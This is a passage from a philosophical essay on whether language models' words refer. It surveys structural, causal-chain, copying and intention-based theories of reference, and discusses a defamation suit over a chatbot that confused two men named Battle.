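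The main objection to this argument dates from 1928. Bertrand Russell had proposed in 1927 that what we know of the physical world is mostly its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

Suppose a model places "man" and "woman" 3 apart, "woman" and "baby" 4 apart, and "man" and "baby" 5 apart. We can pair these words with a teacup, a Tuesday and the number nine, in that order, and stipulate that the paired items are the same distances apart as the words. The two sets then have the same structure. In general, let W be a set of words with a relation R among them, and let f pair each word with a different member of some other collection D. We can define a relation R′ that holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. The paired members of D then have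 the same structure as W, whatever they are. So if a model's concept of humans referred to whatever shares its structure, it would refer to people and also to any sufficiently large collection of teacups.

One can reply that R′ is illegitimate because only real relations should count. The image studies satisfy this rule, since their distances come from photographs and were not invented to fit. The rule excludes most of the rivals, but some remain. For example, three villages can really lie 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart. Othello also has a rival, because a half turn of the board changes every legal game into another legal game, swapping C5 with F4 and E3 with D6. The rules that the model recovered therefore could not tie the token "E3" to its own square rather than to D6.

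The most serious alternative to the view that a language model's concept "human" refers to real people is that it refers to people as texts portray them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes the general problem that a system may match one structure because it matches another, and the second may explain its behaviour better. A language model's concept matches people's lives because it matches what people write, which partly matches their lives. Where writing and life differ, as with the claim that humans use ten per cent of their brains, the concept may fit the writing better. If a concept refers to whatever it fits best, "human" would then refer to people as texts portray them.

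A best-fit theory also gives the wrong result for ordinary mistakes. Luke, the logic student, had read only one thing about Peano, and it was true of Gödel instead. On this theory, Luke's word "Peano" would refer to Gödel, so his false message about Peano would be a true message about Gödel.

### Can structure be enough with some help?

Søgaard can reply that a large vocabulary has few symmetries, so there may be only one good way to map it onto the world, just as there was only one good way to match the distances 3, 4 and 5. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the half-turned board, but it works only after somebody has chosen what to map the words onto. In the image studies, the researchers chose the photographs. Those photographs are of dogs because light from dogs reached a camera, which is a causal connection, not a structural one.

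A successful match shows that someone with pictures could work out what a model's words stand for. That is more than one would expect from Bender and Koller's argument, but working out what a word refers to is different from giving it that reference. Scholars can sometimes decipher an ancient script from its patterns, but its words stood for things long before anyone deciphered them.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that a match can give a state its content if the system exploits the match, meaning that its success at some task depends on it. Some cells in a rat's brain fire at particular places, and the connections among these cells match the layout of the places. If the rat uses them to plan a short route, it succeeds because the match is good. This condition excludes the teacups, because the rat's success doesn't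 depend on them. Othello-GPT also exploits its board, as the flipped discs showed. But its task was to continue lists of moves, and a language model's task in pre-training is to continue text. Success at that task might depend only on a match with what people write. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise calls for a more task-based analysis, because without some criterion for what fixes content, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for representation.

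Rhee proposes replacing the single link between word and object with a "referential profile", an organised set of dispositions to distinguish a thing from others, draw conclusions about it, correct mistakes about it and continue talking about it. A model with a good profile for "Paris" connects the Louvre with the French city, distinguishes that city from Paris, Texas, and treats "Paris is the capital of Germany" as an error. A profile for "human" might similarly connect the word with birth and death, and mark the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains as a myth. This helps to separate people from the characters in texts, because texts also contain corrections of other texts.

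Rhee responds to the teacup example by arguing that the patterns in text are not a bare structure. "Paris" occurs with "Seine" and "airport" because people have lived in the city, mapped it and flown there. He therefore says that a model could come to refer through relations among words, but that these relations don't replace a connection to the world. This is sensible, but it is no longer a defense of the claim that structure is enough by itself, because human practice supplies the connection.

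Profiles also don't fully explain how the test words refer. Holmes probably has a richer profile than Peano. It may include the fact that he is fictional, which would let a model talk about the two men differently, but no amount of detail in a profile makes its subject real. The profile of "you" is much the same whoever is typing, so something outside the profile has to identify the user. Rhee holds that a relation becomes stable in a model only after recurring many times in training. On that view, a woman mentioned only once in the training text would have no profile, yet if the model reproduced the sentence that names her, the name would still seem to refer to her.

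## The case that reference is inherited from the people who wrote the text

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings. It can explain why a name in a model's output seems to refer to a woman whom the training text mentions only once. Whoever wrote about her used the name to refer to her, and the name still refers to her when the model repeats it. If this is right, a model does not have to derive a connection to people from patterns in text, because the writers had already made it.

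### Kripke on names

Many philosophers used to think that a name refers by way of a description. In the version that Kripke attacked, which Koch gives in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, competent speakers associate each name with a description that fits only one thing, or fits that thing best. "Peano" would then refer to whoever best fits what its users believe about Peano. Language models would have trouble referring on this theory. Koch points out that a model may have stored hundreds of facts about Barack Obama, but it is hard to see how it could distinguish the ones that belong to the meaning of his name.

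Kripke objected in *Naming and Necessity* that people can refer to someone even when their information about that person is false or far too limited to identify them. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may know only that he is a famous physicist. That is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, but the speaker is still talking about Feynman. Koch adds the case of Martha, who has spent years with an isolated community in the South Pacific and first hears of Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but when she asks who he is and whether he is still alive, she is still asking about him.

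Kripke proposed that a name's reference usually begins with something like a baptism. Parents name the baby in front of them, or somebody stipulates that a name will stand for whatever fits a certain description. Other people pick up the name in conversation and pass it on, until it reaches speakers who have never met the bearer and can't remember where they first heard of him. These uses form a causal chain, and a speaker at the far end refers to the person at its start. Kripke added that a speaker learning a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't intend this, so he starts a new chain.

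Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting Kripke, argue that "Peano" could refer to Peano even if he did not fit the description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". A defender of descriptions might suggest that speakers at least associate this description with the name. Suppose, however, everyone who knew Peano and Gödel had called both of them "Georg Kreisel", and later writers gave them the names we use. The description would then fit nobody, but "Peano" would still refer to Peano.

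The causal chain also explains the difference between "Peano" and "Sherlock Holmes", which patterns in text could not fully explain. The two names may be used similarly in sentences, but the chain for "Peano" leads back to a baby in Italy, while the chain for "Sherlock Holmes" leads back to Arthur Conan Doyle writing stories.

### Putnam on water and trees

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general terms. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, a speaker from each believes the same things about what they call water, but one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the chemists who later analysed the liquids discovered what water was and did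 not change the meaning of "water", so the word did not mean the same on both planets before then.

We can imagine the same experiment with language models. Suppose writers on both planets happened to produce exactly the same text, and a developer on each planet trained the same program on it in the same way. The two models would have identical parameters. On Putnam's view, "water" would still refer to H2O in the output of one and to XYZ in the output of the other, and no one could tell which was which by examining the parameters.

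Putnam also argued that someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to beeches, because she defers to experts and uses "beech" for whatever they use it for. He called this a division of linguistic labour, since only a few people need to recognise the trees for everybody to be able to talk about them. But almost every speaker can recognise a human being, so a language model trained only on text would be one of the few users of "human" that has to rely on the others.

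### Ants, Luke and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen use these ideas against the argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only form, and form does not determine reference. They agree that it does not, but they write that the text a model learns from consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use", and that those histories determine what the words refer to whether or not the model has any access to them.

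The argument depends on explaining why Luke's false message is about Peano when the ants' identical trail is about nobody. Luke's beliefs can't explain it, because his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Nor can experience, because he has never met Peano. The remaining difference is that Luke learned the name from a sentence whose author learned it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano, while the ants' trail has no such history.

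Now suppose a model trains on the one sentence Luke read and reproduces it. The model has no experience of Peano and no true beliefs about him, but neither did Luke, so neither lack is a reason to deny that the model's word refers. Whether the word refers depends on whether the model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen call this a tricky question and do not claim to settle it. They think models look more like Luke than like the ants, because models use language in ordinary ways and exchange messages with people, which is some evidence that they belong to our speech community.

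One might object that membership in a speech community requires more than exchanging messages. It might also require making basic inferences. Even a person who can't recognise an elm, for example, will infer from "This is an elm" that it is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a language model could easily meet such a requirement, because these inferences connect words with other words.

They finish with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day sends the message "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. This convincingly answers anyone who thinks reference requires eyes and hands. It helps less with the question of whether a model can refer, because Izzy has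 a human mind and plainly wants to get out.

### When copying preserves a chain

A language model is not obviously a speaker, so Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with machines that nobody would call speakers. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of her book. If a page containing the name blows into a faulty photocopier that is running by accident, the word on the resulting copy refers to him too. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic and the copies' reference derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference, but a machine can produce derivative reference if the right causal connection links its output to an original.

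They then ask what happens when the machine does more than copy. Their simplest examples are n-gram models, which choose each word by looking at the n − 1 words before it. If c is those preceding words, a basic n-gram model gives the next word w the probability

P(w | c) = (number of times w follows c in the corpus) ÷ (number of times c occurs in the corpus).

When n is 1,000, c is 999 words long. Hardly any passage of that length occurs twice, so usually only one word has ever followed c, and the model gives that word a probability of 1. The model then copies its source as a photocopier would, and the copied sentences keep their meaning.

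When n is 1, the model, called a unigram model, ignores context and draws each word according to how common it is in the corpus. Lederman and Mahowald picture this as picking a written word at random and copying it, so each "Shakespeare" still descends from an original and refers to the poet. Most of the output, however, is gibberish. Very rarely, the model will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that this string is not a meaningful sentence, because the words were copied from the corpus but their arrangement was not.

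A third machine takes a sentence and replaces every name in it with another name drawn at random from the corpus. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had this thought, but the sentence is meaningful and false. Lederman and Mahowald explain that the machine takes its names from the corpus and its grammar from the input sentence, and that both have a suitable history. Their rough test is whether the output would have a feature if the input had it, and would lack the feature if the input lacked it. The name-swapper passes this test for grammar, because it turns grammatical sentences into grammatical sentences and nonsense into nonsense, while the unigram model fails. For modern language models, which constantly write new sentences, Mandelkern and Linzen report that Lederman and Mahowald appeal to intelligibility, arguing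 that the models produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible.

So random choice does not break a chain by itself, since the name-swapper chooses at random too. The chain breaks when the output would have been the same whatever the earlier uses had been. This also seems a sensible test for single names. If writers had always called Peano "Verdi", a model asked about the axioms of arithmetic would have answered "Verdi", so its use of "Peano" depends on theirs. Now suppose a model makes up a reference to a scientific article and invents an author called Elena Marsh. There may be a real Elena Marsh, but the model would have produced the same name if she had never lived, so the name does not refer to her. (Some names that models invent do seem to refer, to new things introduced in a conversation, and Lederman and Mahowald think this counts against treating models as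 mere copiers.)

A language model, however, computes its output from parameters adjusted using millions of sentences rather than literally copying written words, and it often builds words from smaller pieces. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that tokens are the wrong kind of thing to have a history of reference. For instance, one OpenAI tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has used "lessness" to refer to anything. This objection seems weak. When a typesetter builds the name "Peano" from five letters, none of the letters refers to Peano, but the printed name does, because the typesetter chose the letters based on earlier uses of the whole name.

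Training can also merge several chains, which is a bigger difficulty. In the corpus, "Aristotle" can refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate, and "kiwi" to the bird or the fruit. Mandelkern and Linzen think context can usually separate these uses. They cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, whose vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. If a model writes that Kim won't eat the kiwi, one could also check whether it gives a high probability to the names of other birds. That works for birds and fruit, but it may not work for two accountants called John Smith who lived in the same city. If a model combines facts about both men in one paragraph, there may be no answer to which of them the paragraph is about.

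Derivative reference requires very little, since even the word "Peano" in a unigram model's output has it. The argument from copying therefore supports the claim that "human" in a model's output refers to humans, but not the claim that any of the model's internal states refer to them.

### Whether training can do the work of an intention

Kripke required each new user of a name to intend to keep its reference. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that they don't need any to inherit a name's reference. He argues that Kripke's condition is meant to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, and to exclude cases in which someone decides to call an aardvark "Napoleon". In people, an intention on first learning the name ensures this continuity. Afterwards they use the name more or less automatically, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it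 differently. In a model, training ensures the continuity, because developers build the model to use words as its training text uses them, and it can't decide to use them differently. Koch admits that this depends on how developers happen to build these systems, since someone could train a model to depart from human usage.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, objects to Koch's claim that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts do. Green points out that a model learns words by placing them in a vector space according to their statistics, which does not appear to be how people learn them. People and models also do different things with words. A text may record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, but a model without perception can't look at a ball and describe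 it. Other texts record apologies and warnings, and Koch does not assume that a model can apologise or warn anyone.

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he meant only that developers design models to carry on existing practices of using names, whatever the mechanism. A speaker can refer to Feynman without being able to perceive him, and a person who somehow could not apologise could still use names. This answers Green's examples, although "in just the same way" was an unfortunate phrase. It leaves open whether reproducing a practice is enough to take part in it. Koch compares people, who are free to continue a practice or not, with models, which have no choice. One could say the same of a printing press, which preserves the reference of names without using them.

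Green prefers an argument that does without causal chains. He borrows J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili except that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" is a verb can say "Mbwa anabweka", and "mbwa" will refer to dogs even though the speaker doesn't know it. Dust that settled in the shape of those letters would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. His argument has the advantage of covering words such as "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

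Koch answers that even a phatic act requires an intention to be speaking the language. An English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said the word "go". His other objection would seem decisive to me if Green's account stood alone. Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka". If, unknown to him, someone really has that name, he has not referred to that person, even though his grammar is perfect.

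Grammar treats "Peano", "Holmes" and an invented name all as nouns, so something else must connect a name to the person it refers to. Green can say that the conventions of the language do this, but it is hard to see what the convention for a name could be apart from the history of its use.

### Externalism for users that are not people

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that externalism suits artificial systems once it is modified. Nobody finds out why a coin is valuable by examining its atoms, they write, because its value depends on how people use it. They think it is just as mistaken to look for the content of a neural network's output in its calculations alone. But philosophers designed the standard externalist theories for creatures that point at things, form intentions and have evolved by natural selection. Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general pattern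 of these theories and remove the features peculiar to humans.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. It is trained on old cases that people have labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and is adjusted when its ratings disagree with the labels. No one explicitly fixes what its outputs refer to, but Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training ties the "high risk" output to the property of being high risk, as a baptism ties a name to a baby. Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that the standard theories of reference need such changes, since they think those theories already apply fairly well to language models.

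The repairs do help with events that never happen to human speakers. Suppose a network in Oslo learns to recognise ducks, and someone emails a copy to Austin. Is the copy's output about ducks too? Or suppose a cancer detector keeps adjusting its categories after training until its output no longer matches its original labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer, or it may now be tracking something else. Cappelen and Dever think that many such questions have no settled answer yet, and that the answers may depend on what speech communities decide. Developers copy language models onto many machines and keep training them after pre-training, so both questions apply to a model's use of "human".

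In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that many philosophers apply the wrong theories to language models, because they ask whether a model meets the conditions for having contentful mental states instead of whether its words have meaning. Words depend on a language that already exists, so a system might use them meaningfully without having such mental states. Among the theories Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, which distinguishes producers, who deal with the bearer of a name and keep the practice tied to him, from consumers, who pick the name up from others. On Grindrod's view, a model can't be a producer but can still use a name meaningfully, and the name then has more than the derivative meaning of words on a photocopy.

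Evans thought that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left. As the villagers see more of the newcomer, he becomes the source of most of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him. Koch adapts this to language models by treating the stored statistics about the words around a name as that information. The statistics for "Peano" come from writers whose information came mainly from Peano, so he is the referent. On this account, unlike one based on copying alone, the model's internal state helps determine what a name refers to. But the account makes it harder to say that Luke refers to Peano, because Luke's single piece of information arguably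 comes from what Gödel did.

### Whether history is enough

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not by itself explain what the word refers to. He says an explanation has to cite a difference between what happened and what did not. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan did not, this explains why only John developed paresis, a complication of syphilis. Similarly, the history of "water" on Earth involves H2O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H2O and not XYZ. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not oxygen, because every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen.

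Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could help, since chemists don't call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also ask for a glass of water when thirsty, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. A theory would have to explain which of their uses the rest of us defer to, which is hard to do without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to leave out.

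This is a good objection to the claim that contact with a thing is enough to make a word refer to it, but a weaker one to the claim that a model inherits reference. The first people to use a word for water could see it and drink it, and they meant the liquid. By the time the word reached a training corpus, its writers were already using it for that liquid, and the model inherits that use rather than a bare record of contact. Ostertag would still question the inheritance, because Kripke's account includes an intention at every link. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either is the case. Koch's account of training is meant to show that neither is necessary.

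### From "Peano" to "human"

Kripke thought that terms for natural kinds, including kinds of animal, work much like names. If people introduce the word "gold" for the substance that almost all of a set of samples are made of, the word applies to everything of the same kind, including gold that nobody has found. Koch extends this to social kinds such as money, drawing on philosophers who argue that the account works for any word that depends on sample cases and similarity to them. So whether "human" is a biological or a social kind may not matter much here.

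People learned and taught the word "human", and the older words behind it, in the company of other people, and those people, with their bodies, were the samples, though presumably nobody ever held a naming ceremony. The word then extends to everyone of the same kind, whether or not any text mentions them. If a model inherits the word, it inherits that range too. None of the samples was a pattern of words, so on this account the model's "human" does not refer to one. Suppose again that Twin Earth's writers produce the same text as ours, but that its inhabitants look like us and have a different biology. A model trained there would use "human" to refer to them and not to us.

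Ostertag's question about oxygen applies here too. The people who served as samples were living organisms and persons, meaning beings who can think about themselves and answer for what they do, and most were also speakers. The question is whether they served as samples of organisms, of persons or of speakers. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as". The answer matters in unusual cases.

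| Case | If "human" picks out a kind of organism | If it picks out persons | If it picks out speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby | Included | Disputed | Excluded |
| A patient in a permanent coma | Included | Disputed | Excluded |
| A Martian who talks and reasons | Excluded | Included | Included |

Part of the answer may be that people introduce a word more than once. The philosopher Michael Devitt, whose theory Koch also discusses, held that a term can have many groundings, which are occasions when its users connect it to its referent. Speakers have gone on applying "human" to newborn babies and to people who can't speak, which counts heavily against the last column. They probably wouldn't apply it to the Martian, however clever its conversation, which favours organisms over persons. But when every sample belongs to both kinds, contact with the samples can't show which kind the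 word refers to, and it is hard to avoid appealing to what speakers meant or would say about new cases.

SmartCredit has a similar problem. If its trainers mislabel three applicants as high risk, "high risk" might refer to whatever the labelled cases have in common, or to the property the trainers meant to mark. Cappelen and Dever describe both options. For "human", the second option seems better. Writers sometimes call robots and elves human, but nobody concludes that the word has referred to elves all along.

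The qua problem arises first for human language. If speakers have settled it, a model that inherits their word inherits the solution, and if they have left it partly open, the model's word will be equally vague. On every answer in the table, the word applies to ordinary living people. Evans's theory leaves more room for doubt because it gives weight to where a model's information comes from. Babies write none of the text, and much of its information about humans comes from literate adults. If the dominant source of that information determined what the model's concept was about, the concept might cover fewer people than the word does.

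### Words without a sample

Baggio and Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of words and warn against extending it. "Democracy" and "love" have histories of use, but in their view those histories lead back to concepts rather than to things one could point at. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking, where, and what they have in mind. "Peano" and "human" belong to the class for which the argument works best, so the warning doesn't affect them. But it does affect what a model says about people, because a sentence such as "I care about humans" also contains "I" and "care".

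Baggio and Murphy also have a more general objection, which would apply to names and kind terms too. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people refer and words do not. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, and differ only in what the reader supposes about where they came from. They ask whether we could learn anything about reference from a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, however fluent it became, and they think we obviously could not. Externalists would agree, because the trails have no history of use, so the example supports Mandelkern and Linzen at least as much as it supports their critics.

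Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to judge a model's output as true or false. If a model writes a biography of Peano, readers need to be able to say which parts are wrong. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the text can be about Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, even though the model does not refer to him. For a reader checking the biography, this is close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, because they had left open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

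Inheritance explains "you" least well of the test words. A model could inherit only a rule for using it, such as that "you" stands for the person addressed. Baggio and Murphy worry that a model has no place in physical or social space for "here" to pick out. A user does have such a place, and she is reading the reply. But the history of the word can't determine whether the model is addressing her or only producing text that she reads as addressed to her.

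## The case that nothing refers without a speaker's intention

When someone writes "you" in a letter, the word normally stands for the person she means to address. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that every word depends on its user's intentions in a similar way. They argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models have none of that kind, so their outputs mean nothing. If they are right, "Peano", "human" and "you" refer to nobody in a model's output, however many people have used those words to refer before.

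### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker called Sita who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about the equipment, and on that reading she is right. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, "bat" stood for the animal because Sita had the animal in mind, even though none of her listeners understood it that way.

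Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. But if Sita needs red glasses to see that far, "she" is more likely to be Sita, and with a little more background, either woman could be wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. If a model produced these sentences without such an intention, "she" would refer to neither woman.

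Words such as "tall" depend on a comparison the speaker leaves unstated. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, so "Malik is quite tall" is true if Sita is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

These cases show at most that intentions choose among meanings a word already has. "Peano" and "human" are much less ambiguous than "bat", so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. They point out that any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give the string its meaning in English, but they differ between groups. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. In their view, the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, so without that intention a word has no meaning on that occasion. The intention isn't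 enough by itself, because Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to think her listeners will realise what she means.

Ordinary speakers rarely think about conventions, so this may seem to demand too much of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in her being led to speak by a thought containing the first concept. This requirement is fairly modest, since an internal state only has to stand for the right thing and explain the words produced.

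### Do models have implicit intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models don't meet even this requirement. One reason they give is that a model assigns the same vector to "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't settle what the output means. But only the vector that enters the network stays the same. Later vectors vary with the surrounding words, as BERT's did, so a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that either state represents a bat, but they need a different argument for that.

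Another reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give is that developers train models to predict tokens. If a model has any implicit intention, they write, it is the intention to predict the missing token. But a training goal does not fully determine the states that a network develops in meeting it. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue lists of moves, yet its choices came to depend on an internal state structured like a board. That state is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call implicit beliefs, which they describe as internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them.

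The comparison with Sita giving directions is more persuasive. When someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls which train goes there and tells them. She could phrase the answer in several ways, all expressing the same belief. A model chooses tokens partly at random and may contradict its first answer if asked again. When that happens, it is hard to say that any one belief lay behind the words. But models are much more consistent on some subjects than on others, so this doesn't support a conclusion about all their outputs.

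Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish between thick and thin intentions. On the thick view, a speaker refers to Peano only if she intends to talk about whoever fits her main beliefs about him. Luke, the logic student, is a counterexample, because he refers to Peano even though the man who fits his belief is Gödel. On the thin view, a speaker only needs to intend the name to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. This would still be too demanding if it required conscious thoughts about communities and reference, which young children lack. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider a less demanding version, in which a speaker implicitly represents herself as belonging to a speech community and intends to follow its usage.

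Luke meets this condition, unlike the ants, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. People say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, but one could insist that a real intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen fairly warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, but this doesn't show that models meet the standard that children do.

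Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to follow the community can't settle which kind of bat someone means, because the community uses the word for both. They also deny that someone defers to a community just by picking up a word from it. In their version of Luke's story, a woman called Lucy reads about Peano on a webpage and forms a concept of him, which explains her later uses of his name. If she then calls her pet aardvark "Peano", she needs a second concept, and whether a remark is about the man or the animal depends on which concept led her to make it. They see nothing in a model that could determine what a name refers to in this way.

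The first reply is that thin intentions might be enough for "human" and for "Peano", which nearly always refers to the same man, but they aren't enough for a name that many people share.

### How meaningless text could be informative

If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs a sentence like "A bat is a mammal that can fly." The reader assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, because otherwise the sentence would be irrelevant and obviously false. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and they think the pretence is often worthwhile because it leads to true beliefs. They benefited from it themselves when they got the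 average height of a five-year-old boy for the Malik example from ChatGPT.

The pretence often works because the text, unlike the ants' coincidental trail, depends on what people wrote. One could reply that the text therefore preserves their meanings too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, since the copier preserves what Carson meant, but they deny that a model does the same. They even reject Lederman and Mahowald's claim that a model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible.

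Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the denial with an imaginary language, English\*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on the writings of English\* speakers would plausibly learn the same parameters as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. They infer that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But those writings are perfectly intelligible to speakers of English\*, so the example changes the text's meaning but not its intelligibility. A photocopier would also produce identical copies of a page of English and a matching page of English\*, so if the argument worked against models, it would work against photocopies.

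The philosopher Jessica Pepp gives a different reply in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* She distinguishes subjectivist semantics, on which words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, from consumerist semantics, on which they get it from the language being used. She argues that human speech has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the second. Her view explains why Sita's intention matters so much without implying that text produced without intention is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what makes the output English and not some other possible language that looks the same. The obvious answer is its history, so Pepp's view probably needs to draw on externalism.

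### Two men called Battle

Shared names raise the same problem as "bat" in practice. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use them to argue against Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a system associates with it. Millions of men are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model associates with the name, then a chatbot that greets another Muhammad and tells him his credit score would be referring to the boxer rather than to the man it is addressing.

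A dispute of this kind reached an American court in 2023, when Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft. He alleged that its Bing search engine and its chatbot, Copilot, produced results that confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024). Eugene Volokh, a law professor who ran the search himself, identified the plaintiff as a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor, and the other man as Jeffrey Leon Battle, who tried to join the Taliban shortly after September 11, 2001 (*New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, The Volokh Conspiracy).

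In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh said that Bing's summary began with the professor's career, then introduced the conviction with "however" and only the surname. He thought an ordinary search might have shown two separate stories, and a user could then have realised that there were two men. The law firm BCLP quotes the complaint as saying that the summary linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle.

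If the sentence about prison came from the page that the summary linked to, a simple chain theory suggests that "Battle" referred to Jeffrey Leon Battle, because the writers of that page were using his name. The sentence would then be true, and the summary would consist of true statements about two different men. That is hard to accept, because the professor would have no false statement to complain about. A chain theorist could add that a surname repeated within a passage usually refers to the person whom the passage has just introduced. But then the word is connected to both men, and the theory doesn't determine which connection fixes its reference.

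For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the word referred to neither man, and the sentence was neither true nor false. Their theory works better for a human researcher who had the professor in mind and carelessly copied a line from the wrong file, because she would have said something false about the professor. But if she had thought all along that the two files described one man, her intention might not single out either of them, so intentions don't always determine what people's words refer to either.

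The answer is clearest under a reader-based theory. Someone who types the professor's name into a search box and reads the summary will take all of it to be about him, so the sentence about prison is a false statement about the professor. American defamation law is similar in that a statement concerns the plaintiff if its recipients reasonably understand it to be about him. What the publisher knew or intended matters to whether the publisher was at fault, but a court doesn't have to find that the chatbot meant anybody.

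A victory for Battle would not have refuted Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because ersatz meaning can ruin a reputation as easily as genuine meaning can. The court never decided the question. Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and the terms of service required arbitration, so in October 2024 the judge sent the dispute to an arbitrator and put the case on hold.

A drawback of reader-based theories outside court is that they must distinguish sentences people write from sentences formed by accident, without considering the mind of a writer. Lederman and Mahowald point out that readers could understand a sentence that the wind blew into the sand as easily as one that a person wrote there, though only the person's seems to mean anything.

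### Whether the designers' intentions can help

A bank's computer sends thousands of messages containing customers' names, and nobody at the bank has those customers in mind. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive offers from the same bank. Each message for "Samuel" is still definitely about one of them, because the customer meant himself when he filled in a form, and the bank and its clients share a standing intention that its messages will refer to the people on its forms.

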